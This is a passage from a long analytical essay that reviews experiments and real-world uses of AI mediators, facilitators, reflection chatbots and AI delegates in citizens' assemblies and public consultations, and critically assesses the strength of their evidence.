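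Layers can distort a majority, however. Suppose that each statement followed the larger side. A view could then win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes such an extreme case very unlikely, but it creates a different problem for minorities. If 30 per cent of residents held a view, they would outnumber the others at only about five of the 100 tables, and would probably lose in every cluster. Their influence would depend on whether the table statements recorded dissent and whether the machine preserved it in the two later rounds of summarising. The experiments with critiques are encouraging about the first step, but they did not test the later two. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that LLM summaries tend to under-represent minority views.

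Adding people also does not reduce the time and effort each of them must put in. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that a tool like this speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. If a thousand people each spend 15 minutes on one question, they spend 250 hours in total.

### Fifteen minutes and several months

Counting all three hours of the virtual assembly, participants spent about 20 minutes on each question. Members in Snohomish County spent about 40 hours on one subject, or 120 times as long. They heard experts, disputed the remit and rewrote proposals together. DeepMind's participants had no expert evidence, and the AI mediator does not check facts, so a false figure that all five members of a group believe may well end up in their statement.

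Short experiments are still good at isolating causes. DeepMind varied one step across many groups, so it could tell whether the critiques improved the final text. In one long assembly, too much else would happen for an organiser to tell. DeepMind's results are good evidence that people like the statements, that critiques improve them and that a common text brings opinions slightly closer within an hour.

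The experiments are poor evidence about what happens when something is at stake. The sessions had no real consequences, so participants had little reason to be dishonest. In a real dispute over closing a school, a resident who mildly opposed closure might claim to be furious. The group statements behaved somewhat like an average of the members' positions, and a member can shift an average by exaggerating. If four people are at 4 on a ten-point scale and one is at 8, the average is 4.8, but if the last person claims to be at 10, it rises to 5.2. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine treats stated opinions as sincere, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They also do not know whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes, or whether they would keep trusting the machine through a political fight.

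Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that only the AI mediator's designers had tested it. An independent trial could use an assembly to which a council had promised to respond, with half the tables using the mediator and the rest drafting their statements without it. Six months later, the organisers could ask members on the losing side in both groups whether they still accepted the result.

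## Experiments with AI facilitators, preparation tools and delegates

The participants in DeepMind's experiments never spoke to one another. Other researchers have tried AI in discussions where people do talk, either to run the meeting or to prepare people for it. A few have also tried AI delegates, which speak in people's place. Of these three uses, facilitators take over the least of the citizen's role, because members still do all the arguing, and delegates take over the most.

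### A moderator made of timers and polls

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform puts 8 to 15 people in a video call with no human moderator. Its developers built it for Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, in which participants exchange views and question experts but do not have to agree on anything. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, some of them in forums run by Meta, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. A typical session works like this:

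1. The software plays instructions and asks members to introduce themselves.
2. It introduces each item on the agenda and displays arguments for and against, which the organisers have vetted.
3. A member who wants to speak clicks a button and gets 45 seconds. Anyone else who clicks joins a queue that everybody can see. A member with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds.
4. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group. If one member stays quiet for about three minutes, it prompts that person privately, sometimes suggesting the argument that the group has discussed least.
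5. Any member can call a poll on moving to the next item. If the group runs 20 per cent over its time, the software moves on anyway.
6. In the last 15 minutes, members propose questions for a panel of experts, edit them and choose two.

Most of this needs no AI, but the platform uses AI to transcribe speech, track which arguments have come up and flag possibly abusive remarks for a human supervisor to deal with. The platform does not summarise the discussion or correct false statements because, under Fishkin's guidelines, human moderators are also meant to stay out of the substance.

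Even simple rules shape a discussion. A poll to move on passes if at least two people reply and more than half of them agree, so two people could end an item if nobody else answered. The 45-second limit applies to each turn, so a talkative member can take one turn after another while the rest stay silent. The developers tried a weighted queue that shared out time slightly more equally, but dropped it because testers preferred a queue they could follow. Organisers have the most influence, since they write the agenda and choose the arguments on the screen. If members wanted to discuss something else, as some did in Snohomish County, another member could report them as off-topic.

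### Automated and human moderators compared

*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compared a Japanese Deliberative Poll on the platform with an earlier face-to-face one on a very similar topic. Participants in the two polls were about equally satisfied. But different people took part at different times, so a difference between the groups could have hidden a difference between the moderators.

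A Finnish experiment in 2023 avoided this problem by randomly assigning its 671 participants to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes online with an automated moderator, online with a human one, or face to face with a human one. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, an account from Finland's public innovation fund, reports that opinions moved the same way in all three settings. Support for legalising cannabis rose, for example, and support for abolishing the duty on diesel fell. The political scientist Kimmo Grönlund said that the setting did not seem to have a significant effect on people's opinions or their experience. A similar trial in Nepal, where participants on the platform used only audio, mostly confirmed these findings.

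These trials are good evidence that discussion does not break down without a human moderator, but weaker evidence that automated moderators are as good as human ones. With about 220 people in each Finnish setting, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. Members of the same group also influence one another, which makes small gaps harder to find. Gelauff and colleagues say they have not managed to reproduce online the camaraderie that develops over coffee and shared meals. McKinney and Chwalisz had the same worry about trust.

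### Climate and energy, 2021

In September 2021, the platform hosted the largest Deliberative Poll until then. Fishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, report that 962 Americans in 104 small groups discussed climate and energy, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. The participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. They changed significantly more than the control group on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans.

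Fishkin and colleagues call this depolarisation, meaning that the average positions of the two parties moved closer together. Most of the movement was among Republicans, whose support for climate action rose on many questions from about 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, though most remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. Mouffe could reply that one side had largely won the argument, which is different from two sides learning to live with a conflict.

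The experiment compared a package of briefing papers, expert panels and discussion with no intervention. It shows that the package can change minds with an automated moderator, but not how much the moderator contributed. The research organisation NORC also recruited the two samples separately, so people willing to spend hours deliberating may have differed from people who only had to fill in a survey. The researchers adjusted for traits such as age, education and party, but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

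A year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, they asked both groups which party should control Congress. Among people who said climate was the most important issue for their vote, participants were 10 per cent more likely than the control group to want the Democrats in charge. Among those who gave climate no importance, participants were 23 per cent less likely to want this. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or the state of democracy, which participants had not discussed. They conclude that deliberation helped people connect their policy views with their vote.

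Any effect after a year is impressive, but this comparison is weakened by the fact that deliberation also changed how important climate was to people. Someone who came to care about climate through the discussions would count among those who found it important, but the same person in the control group would not. The researchers were therefore comparing somewhat different kinds of people. They also tested whether deliberation indirectly affected party preference by changing people's worry, beliefs and knowledge about climate, and found an indirect effect on only three of six measures.

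Fishkin and colleagues offer mass deliberation partly as an answer to Lafont, who objects to asking the public to defer to a small sample. If most people could deliberate as the sample does, fewer would need to defer. The platform makes mass deliberation cheaper, but people still have to attend and to have thought about the subject.

### Seven minutes of questions

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot improves the discussion that follows. Like Aoyama's tool, the chatbot questions people and does not write their opinions for them. The 1,173 American participants first read a neutral summary of one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes; live facial recognition by police; or ending federal funding for public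 broadcasters. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- No reflection: they watched an unrelated video.
- Fixed questions: they wrote about their view and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how somebody who disagreed might argue.
- AI questions: they covered the same ground in conversation with a chatbot, which had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences.

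Afterwards they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, with everyone in a group coming from the same condition.

The researchers compared the 391 discussions using the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists published in 2003 to score messages against Habermas's standards for good argument. For justification, a message gets 0 if it only states a position, 1 if it gives a reason without linking it properly to the conclusion, 2 for one complete justification and 3 for two. For its treatment of counterarguments, it gets 0 if it ignores them, 1 if it insults them, 2 if it acknowledges them neutrally and 3 if it says something good about them. Five other items cover whether the writer responds to others, appeals to the common good or to a group's interests, respects the groups a policy affects, respects other people's proposals, and looks for a compromise.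 An LLM scored every relevant message, and the researchers averaged the totals for each group.

The table gives the differences between conditions in standard deviations. Groups with "opposing views" had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views | Groups without opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions against the video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
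| AI questions against fixed questions | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Fixed questions against the video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Only the four figures for AI questions in the first two columns are statistically significant. An effect of 0.31 means about 62 per cent of the groups with AI questions scored above the middle group in the video condition, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot had made no difference. The chatbot did not help groups without opposing views, and the members of those groups became more extreme as they talked.

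Other results were weaker. None of the seven items individually differed significantly between the AI and video conditions, and only justification did between AI and fixed questions. Just after the chat, people who had used the chatbot rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons about a quarter of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people in the other two conditions. By the end of the discussion, that difference was no longer significant. Chatbot users reported more empathy for opponents than people who had answered fixed questions, but not significantly more than people who had watched the video. The chatbot had no significant effect on how certain people felt. Fixed questions lowered people's confidence that they understood the policy and made their views slightly more extreme before they met their groups.

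The trial's results are also somewhat reassuring about the risk that the chatbot steers people's opinions. Participants in all three conditions changed their views by about three-quarters of a point in total, and in the same direction. Those who had talked to the chatbot made more of that change before the discussion started.

Part of the chatbot's advantage over fixed questions may have come from new arguments rather than from the questions themselves. The chatbot could introduce an argument from the other side, which a fixed list could not. For example, when one participant opposed facial recognition, it brought up the value of quickly identifying suspects in a crowd.

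Gemma, the Google model that questioned the participants, also scored their discussions. If it encouraged the kind of phrasing that it rates highly, scores could rise without better arguments. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of a second Google model and human raters. The second model's scores for the discussion groups had a correlation of 0.88 with Gemma's. The human raters scored 108 messages, and their totals had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's. But the correlation was only 0.05 on respect for the groups that a policy affects, so that part of the score is less trustworthy than the total.

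### Building a delegate

Better preparation takes even more of people's time. *Habermolt*, which describes a public platform for AI delegates, argues that human attention is now the limit on scale. A delegate takes part while its user does something else, so the user can have a say in decisions that would otherwise be made without her.

On the platform, an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it thinks it knows enough about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements that agents have proposed and may add one of its own. The platform then picks a winning statement using the Habermas Machine's voting rule. The user doesn't have to know that the discussion exists. When *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

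Nobody has compared these opinions with what the users would have written. The paper instead measures how similar the opinions in one discussion are to each other, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.65 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that an LLM fills the gaps in its notes with what it would usually say about the subject. If so, 1,000 delegates would express far fewer than 1,000 different points of view.

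Users could correct anything their agents did, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform's own software ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction could change what an agent wrote in future, but not what it had already said in other discussions. An agent that joins more discussions can save its user more attention, but it also gives the user more to check.

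### What gives a delegate influence

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had delegates argue in rounds while another AI drafted the policy. They began with simulated people, who were so easily satisfied that the delegates agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents. The researchers therefore switched to a task with winners and losers, dividing a budget between four priorities.

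They measured a delegate's success by how much the final budget overlapped with the one wanted by the person it represented. Suppose a person wants to split the money between four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group decides on 25 per cent each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. This counts each point moved from one priority to another twice, so only 20 per cent of the money has moved and the overlap is 80 per cent.

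In 5,947 discussions, people got closer to what they wanted if they told their delegates to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Asking for exaggerated percentages also helped, but less than asking for the percentages they actually wanted. Delegates that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling a delegate to be more analytical or more personal made no significant difference.

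An assembly facilitator tries to stop loud or stubborn members from dominating. AI delegates bring this inequality back in a form that is harder to see, since it can depend on a private instruction or on which model a person can afford. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each delegate may speak, but have not tested this. Organisers could also give every delegate the same model and instructions, but the delegates' opinions might then become even more alike.

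### How people feel about being represented

The researchers then asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting a budget, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI delegate interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget itself. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI.

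According to the paper's summary, delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The first figure comes from one of three measures of satisfaction, and the same calculation gives about 58 and 40 per cent for the other two. Participants in direct discussion were also talking to machines, so the experiment does not show how delegates compare with human deliberation. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split evenly between choosing that and choosing a delegate.

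Participants generally agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately, but their perception of this accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. If errors had caused the preference, better models could remove it. The result fits, but does not prove, the fifth premise of Arendt's argument, that taking part has value apart from the outcome. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Others struggled to keep up with the direct discussion and were glad to have a representative.

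### Positions their people have never considered

Discussion produces new proposals, and a delegate has to respond to them without consulting the person it represents. Suppose a resident tells her delegate that the village school should stay open. Another delegate suggests moving a clinic into half of the building, and all the delegates agree. Her delegate had to guess what she would think of an idea she has never heard. One simulated discussion even produced a proposal for whistleblower protection for AI agents that report the behaviour of other agents.

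The resident could approve the clinic afterwards, but she would be judging a result without having heard the arguments for it. Enríquez and colleagues reject delegation for this reason, arguing that people must take part to gain the benefits of deliberation, such as empathy and changing one's mind. *Habermolt* largely concedes this, since its agents do most of the deliberating and the platform cannot measure whether users learn anything from the results.

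There is some evidence that they might. In the experiment with 746 people, participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points after a delegate represented them, and by 15.4 points after they took part directly. But people rarely give exactly the same four numbers twice, and the study had no control group that answered again without going through one of the three processes. Some of both changes may therefore be ordinary variation in people's answers.

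A defender of delegates can reply that most people would otherwise have had no say. This is a fair answer for the fifteenth discussion in a month, which hardly anyone would attend in person, but not if organisers count delegates as participants or if people who would have come send a delegate instead. Anthis and colleagues also recommend delegates for decisions that depend on confidential information held by companies or governments. In such a case, a citizen could not check her delegate's work because she would not be allowed to see the information that had changed its position.

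### What the experiments leave out

Participants spent far less time together than members of a citizens' assembly do. The groups in the chatbot trial had ten minutes. The Stanford platform hosted a US deliberation on climate and energy in September 2021, apparently the one Fishkin studied. According to the platform's records, the small groups were scheduled to meet for five hours, and the average participant attended a little over three.

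Paying participants also limits what the trials can show. Li and colleagues paid people $20 an hour, with a bonus for those who wrote the most messages, so nearly everyone assigned to reflect did so. They acknowledge that many people would skip the reflection in real life, but they did not test what happens when only one member of a group has prepared.

None of these experiments made a decision that participants had to live with. Participants in a Deliberative Poll do not vote at the end because, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, "no political authority is waiting for their judgment". If a real budget depended on the result, people would have good reason to discover and exploit the fact that stubborn delegates get more. Four-fifths of the people who tried delegates were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

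A more basic problem with the quality scores is that the index rewards weighing both sides, so it gives little credit to a person who knows something the others do not. Two participants in the chatbot trial strongly opposed facial recognition throughout. One, who had talked to the chatbot, told the group that the technology could help to find missing people but was open to abuse, and averaged 7.4 points a message. The other, who had answered the fixed questions, wrote that police in the town were stalking their wives and exes, and averaged 3.8. The scoring also left out messages about procedure. A member in Snohomish asked why they were there if the county had already gone ahead. This was one of the most political remarks of the weekend, and the trial's method would probably have discarded it as irrelevant.

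## What happened when governments, parties and companies used the tools

Governments, parties and companies have used these tools on questions with real consequences. Micah Weinberg, a scholar at the think tank Carnegie California, argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that the tools for large-scale deliberation are ready, but that public institutions lack the staff, purchasing rules, audits and laws to use them responsibly.

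Four questions help to test this claim: whether the organisers chose participants by lot, whether participants exchanged reasons with one another, what the software did, and whether anything changed as a result. The first two distinguish a citizens' assembly from a consultation, in which an authority collects views from whoever responds. Many of the large-scale successes that supporters report are consultations.

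| Case | Chosen by lot? | Exchanged reasons? | What the software did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan, from 2014 | No | Not while voting online; some did in live meetings | Grouped people by their votes | New rules on ride-hailing, among other things |
| Engaged California, 2025 | No | Mostly separate contributions | Sorted contributions into themes | Advice on rebuilding after fires; effect unclear |
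| Team Mirai, Japan | No | With a chatbot | Answered questions and collected suggestions | The party won 11 seats |
| Meta's forums with Stanford | Yes, by sampling | Yes | Managed speaking turns | Unclear |
| EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Provided a virtual meeting place | The European Commission cited the panel in a policy paper |
| Deschutes County, Oregon, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Recorded and analysed discussions | 23 proposals, which local bodies are working on |
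| Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 2026 | Yes | Yes, mostly in language groups | Transcribed, summarised, translated and helped with drafting | Recommendations to the city |

### A consultation of 100,000 people?

Weinberg's largest example comes from the months before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Weinberg says that AI tools processed input from over 100,000 respondents, and that the resulting themes contributed to the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed at the summit.

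The government's own records describe a much smaller consultation. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the preparations that officials updated the day before the summit, reports 24 events attended by hundreds of people and organisations, with "many more" taking part in online question sessions. It does not mention AI analysis. A week after the summit, Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that the government had gathered feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan* adds that only the question sessions, held on X and LinkedIn, were open to the public. "Many more" could include 100,000 respondents, but ministers who called their dialogue "truly inclusive" would very likely have mentioned that many. The available evidence is too weak to cite this consultation as a success for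 AI.

Weinberg's example of Fort Collins, Colorado, is more believable. The city used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed land-use policy. Weinberg says a municipal government could not have done this before. At five minutes a response, though, one official could read them all in about 333 hours, or a little over eight working weeks. AI usefully saved much of that time, but residents were still writing to the city, not to one another.

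### Polis, vTaiwan and Engaged California

The best-known large consultations took place on vTaiwan, which volunteers and officials in Taiwan set up in 2014. It uses a program called Polis to find out where the public agrees. Polis records each vote as 1 for agreeing with a statement, −1 for disagreeing and 0 for passing. With 100 statements, each person is a point in a space with 100 dimensions. Polis flattens this space into a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation as possible, so that people who voted alike appear close together. It then divides the map into groups of neighbours. Polis doesn't need a language model for this because it uses only the votes, not the meaning of the statements.

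Polis then looks for statements with support in every group. Suppose 100 people vote on ride-hailing apps and fall into a group of 60 and a group of 40:

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Everyone | Rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apps should set their own fares | 95% agree | 5% agree | 59% agree | 0.05 |
| App drivers should pass the same test as taxi drivers | 55% agree | 55% agree | 55% agree | 0.30 |

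The first statement wins on a simple count, but Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, which puts the second ahead. This stops a large group from winning on numbers alone. But the votes don't record why people agreed. One person may want a driving test to protect passengers, while another wants it to put the apps out of business.

Taiwan's government used the method in 2015, when taxi drivers were protesting against Uber. After the online voting, officials met Uber, taxi representatives and others in a meeting that anyone could watch live. The debate was therefore mainly among organised interests, and most online voters only watched. The government then wrote rules that allowed app-based taxis with licensed and insured drivers, but the conflict continued. Uber suspended its service in 2017 over heavy fines, returned two months later by working with car-rental companies, and faced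 tighter rules in 2019.

vTaiwan's organisers say it dealt with 26 issues in its early years and that about 80 per cent of them led to government action. That is a respectable record, given that the government was free to ignore the results. But the count does not show what ministries would have done without vTaiwan, and it would overstate vTaiwan's influence if they mainly brought it questions they already wanted to settle.

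Weinberg praises Polis for letting participants watch the groups form, and anyone can use its code. Yet few governments have followed Taiwan in using it. The technology journalist Mike Masnick pointed out that Polis had been available for a decade without spreading widely, on a 2025 panel that appears in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*. The software's price can't explain this, which supports Weinberg's view that the obstacles are mostly political.

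California's state government first used its platform, Engaged California, to ask people how to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Weinberg argues that only AI can sort contributions on such a complicated subject at that scale. On the same panel as Masnick, Puja Ohlhaver, a researcher at Harvard, said the platform was looking for "low-hanging-fruit common ground". Finding that common ground may speed up some decisions, but it leaves the hardest ones unresolved, such as whether to rebuild at all in places likely to burn again.

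Weinberg does not say which decisions the platform changed, but suggests that organisers and independent auditors could use AI to find out by matching people's proposals with later laws and decisions. They could then publish which proposals officials used and which they discarded. For Engaged California, such a list would be more useful than a count of contributions.

### A party that has to face the voters

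In Japan, the political party Team Mirai, founded by Takahiro Anno, used its chatbot to answer questions about its policies and gather suggestions. Voters asked over 38,000 questions and made about 6,000 suggestions. The party later won 11 seats in the lower house of parliament in 2026.

The chatbot received more than six questions for every suggestion, so it seems to have been used more to explain the party's policies than to collect new ones. We can't tell from the party's seats whether the chatbot won votes, because the party also had candidates, a programme and plenty of publicity. The people who used the chatbot were volunteers and probably liked technology more than most people do.

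Voters can still punish Team Mirai's politicians for choosing badly among the suggestions, which is the advantage Wichers saw in the party. The party can also keep pressing for a proposal after the first refusal, which partly answers the complaint that assemblies bring individuals together and then send them home. It holds 11 of 465 seats, so it will have to bargain with other parties to turn any suggestion its software collects into law.

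### The European Citizens' Panels

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has held citizens' panels since 2022. Its panel on virtual worlds brought together 150 randomly selected people for three weekends in 2023. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, accuse the organisers in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) of creating the appearance of public support for a policy that the Commission had already chosen.

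For the second weekend, the organisers commissioned a virtual world in which each participant controlled an avatar. Other observers' notes suggest that it added little. Participants received virtual-reality goggles, but most of the discussion took place on ordinary video calls, and the virtual world was an obstacle for older people and those less used to technology. At another panel that spring, on studying and training abroad, organisers used the image generator DALL-E to create portraits of people the policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel itself, although better recruitment would have allowed some of them to speak for themselves.

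Most of Petit and Oleart's argument is about choices people made. The organisers asked participants what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", and so took for granted that development should go ahead. Commission staff were the largest group of experts, followed by academics, then companies and consultants. Renault's speaker brought a promotional film, and no critic replied to it. Experts answered participants' questions on the last day of the first weekend, alongside an improvised-comedy troupe that gave joke answers. In the final weekend, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

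The panel produced 23 recommendations. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. The Commission published its policy on virtual worlds three months later. According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission acknowledged the panel but used its recommendations mostly where they supported the Commission's own arguments.

In the organisers' defence, they wanted citizens to inform a policy while the Commission was still writing it, and a panel with three weekends needs a limited question. Participants could speak in their preferred language through interpreters, voted on every recommendation and heard back from the Commission at an online event in 2024. Pope (2026) argues in *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?*, based on an EU panel, that randomly selected people can find common cause in 24 languages. Even Petit and Oleart accept that there is nothing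 wrong with citizens agreeing with official policy.

The evidence that the organisers set narrow limits is strong, because anyone can check the wording of the question. It is harder to know whether those limits produced the business-friendly recommendations, because no second panel considered the subject with an open question and more critics among its experts. Perhaps most participants would have favoured investment anyway.

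The charge of steering is more convincing for a 60-person panel on AI that Belgium's government held in 2024. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers thought participants had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the mix of experts for the last one to "re-balance" the participants' views. When a participant asked why nobody had mentioned Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator cut in and moved on to someone else. The organisers also tried AI transcription in some groups, without success. Better transcription would have left a fuller record of the steering but would not have prevented it.

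### Meta's forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has come closer than any of these governments to deliberation on a large scale. In a 2024 interview with Democracy Technologies, Landemore described a forum that Meta ran with Fishkin's team at Stanford for about 6,000 people around the world. They met in groups of 8 to 12 who shared a language, and software did basic facilitation but no translation. Without the software, 500 to 750 groups would have needed human facilitators. Landemore had heard that many participants asked for one another's email addresses, which suggests that people can form some attachment in a group that software runs.

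Landemore was much less happy about what came next. She called the companies "completely intransparent about the outcomes", and said that even she, who knew the organisers fairly well, could not find out what would happen to the recommendations. She thought it sounded increasingly like "a big PR push". She was not hostile to such work, having advised OpenAI on its own programme for democratic input. She also noted that Meta's next forum, on AI, had only 1,500 participants and cost a third as much, and she expected companies to stop if they saw no profit in it.

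In these forums the company chooses the question, pays for the platform and decides what to do with the answers, and the participants cannot vote it out. Landemore's August 2026 plan for AI companies to consult their users has the same weakness. The companies could reduce this weakness by promising beforehand to publish the full results and to give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

### Recording an assembly in Oregon

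Some organisers have used AI to support a conventional citizens' assembly. For a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers sent 12,750 invitations and drew 30 members by lot, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step* (2024). The centre recorded the entire assembly, including the small groups, on a platform from the non-profit Cortico, which the Rockefeller Foundation says used AI to synthesise the discussions. The members wrote the recommendations themselves, and staff did not edit them.

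Recordings of this kind let researchers study how an assembly reached its conclusions. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) describes using LLMs to map people's suggestions and reconstruct how each member's views changed. This could show whether members changed their minds after hearing a reason or after learning what most others thought, which DeepMind's experiments left open. Keeping a record of every half-formed remark could also make members more cautious.

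In DemocracyNext's *A year of action in Deschutes County*, the organisers say that local leaders have been working to put the 23 proposals into practice. However, officials might have adopted some of them without the assembly.

### Forty people and their languages in Esch

The best-documented assembly with AI took place between March and June 2026 in Esch-sur-Alzette, a city of 38,000 people in Luxembourg. *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026), written for Snakke & Co., the firm that ran the assembly, describes the process. The city invited 10,000 residents to help rethink its public spaces. Of these, 551 registered, and the organisers selected 40, balancing them by gender, age, nationality, education, neighbourhood and years in the city. The assembly had one seat for every 950 residents, a far larger share than in Snohomish County.

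Language was the main practical difficulty. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) explains that the organisers first mixed languages at each table and asked facilitators and members to translate. Conversation slowed and some people hesitated to speak. After the first session, the organisers grouped members by language instead. Human interpreters worked in the plenary sessions, and one member took part in the French-speaking groups while her husband interpreted into Turkish.

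A phone on each table ran Dembrane, an AI program that transcribed the conversation without identifying the speakers. Members could pause it to speak off the record. At the end of a discussion, members and facilitators reviewed Dembrane's analysis and corrected its errors. The program then translated the result for the other groups, so a facilitator who knew no French could read in English what the French-speaking tables had discussed.

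Translation software therefore let people without a common language read about each other's conversations afterwards, but it did not bring them into one conversation, which is what supporters of AI in assemblies hope it will do. Members who spoke several languages could change groups, but the others learned what people at other tables thought mainly through interpreters and summaries. Even with only 40 people, members depended partly on summaries, as most would in a very large assembly.

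Asking members to correct the analysis was a good safeguard, which Weinberg recommends for all such tools. It works best when members check text in their own language. A Luxembourgish speaker who knows no Portuguese can't tell whether the Portuguese version of her group's summary softens a complaint.

### From 91 ideas to a vote

Members wrote 91 "guiding ideas" over the three themed sessions. These became 30 drafting ideas, which members developed into 12 recommendations with 80 specific actions. Snakke's team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process documents and to help with structure and drafting, and used DeepL for some translation. Anton and Thielen say that the members' cards and worksheets remained the main source, and that staff checked everything the AI produced.

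Merging 91 ideas into 30 gave the most room for influence. In DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, practitioners describe an "instant lacklustreness" when AI takes over this work and members feel it is no longer theirs. The essay treats Esch as a better example because members were given a summary to revise. If the organisers published the original 91 ideas beside the 30, residents could judge the merging for themselves.

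City officials then reviewed the 80 actions before the vote. They rated 52 as feasible, 7 as feasible with adjustments, 15 as unclear and 6 as not feasible for now. Members could keep an idea officials had rejected. The review gave members useful information, but it also let the city influence the recommendations it would later receive. Officials may have rated about two-thirds of the actions feasible as written because members were realistic, or because members asked mostly for things the city was comfortable with.

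Members voted on 6 June by agreeing, registering a minor concern or making a serious objection. Anyone with a serious objection had to stand up, which takes more courage than voting anonymously by phone, as in Snohomish County. A recommendation would fail if more than 8 members objected, because the limit was 20 per cent of 40 members. But in each of the six votes on the first recommendation, about reducing the space for cars, the counts add up to only 28. Six objections would exceed 20 per cent of 28 people, whereas the rule required nine. This did not affect those six results, because none of the votes drew more than one objection. Still, the organisers should have based the limit on the number of people voting.

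The official text also contains what reads like a drafter's note that nobody removed. A passage on cars includes a warning that a proposed limit on parking time "should not be presented as an adopted element unless confirmed elsewhere". Either a person or Claude could have written the note, but the final check missed it.

The members handed their recommendations to the city on 25 June. Among other things, they asked for regular citizens' assemblies and a public report on what happens to every recommendation. Anton and Thielen's account ends with the handover and includes a promise of follow-up but no decisions.

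### Who wrote the case reports?

Most of what is known about Esch comes from people who helped run it. Snakke wrote the official account. DemocracyNext had worked with the city for 18 months and published its lessons before the assembly finished. Evelien Nieuwenburg, a co-founder of Dembrane, helped the facilitators use her company's product during the sessions. Jorim Theuns, another co-founder (DemocracyNext, 2026), co-wrote the paper on deliberative muscles (DemocracyNext, *Join the Conversation*, 2026), which presents Esch as a good use of AI.

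These authors were frank about some problems, including the failure of the mixed tables. But they all had reasons to hope that the assembly would succeed, and they had no similar assembly without AI to compare it with. Facilitators said that Dembrane took pressure off them. A second note-taker at each table might have done the same, and might also have noticed when somebody looked upset. DemocracyNext also says that choosing not to have a single working language made the group more representative. This is plausible, but the organisers also set quotas for nationality, which would have helped whatever the language.

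The University of Luxembourg's independent evaluation should help, though it too covers only one assembly. The next city could learn more by using the software at half the tables, chosen at random, and human note-takers at the rest. Members could then judge whether the summaries reflected what they had said, and researchers could count how many of each table's ideas reached the final vote.

### Staff, contracts and law

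Weinberg writes that the shortage of institutional capacity "is not a problem with a technical solution," meaning that better software will not help a government that cannot buy, check or supervise it. Critics who draw on Arendt use nearly the same words, but they mean that political questions have no technically correct answer.

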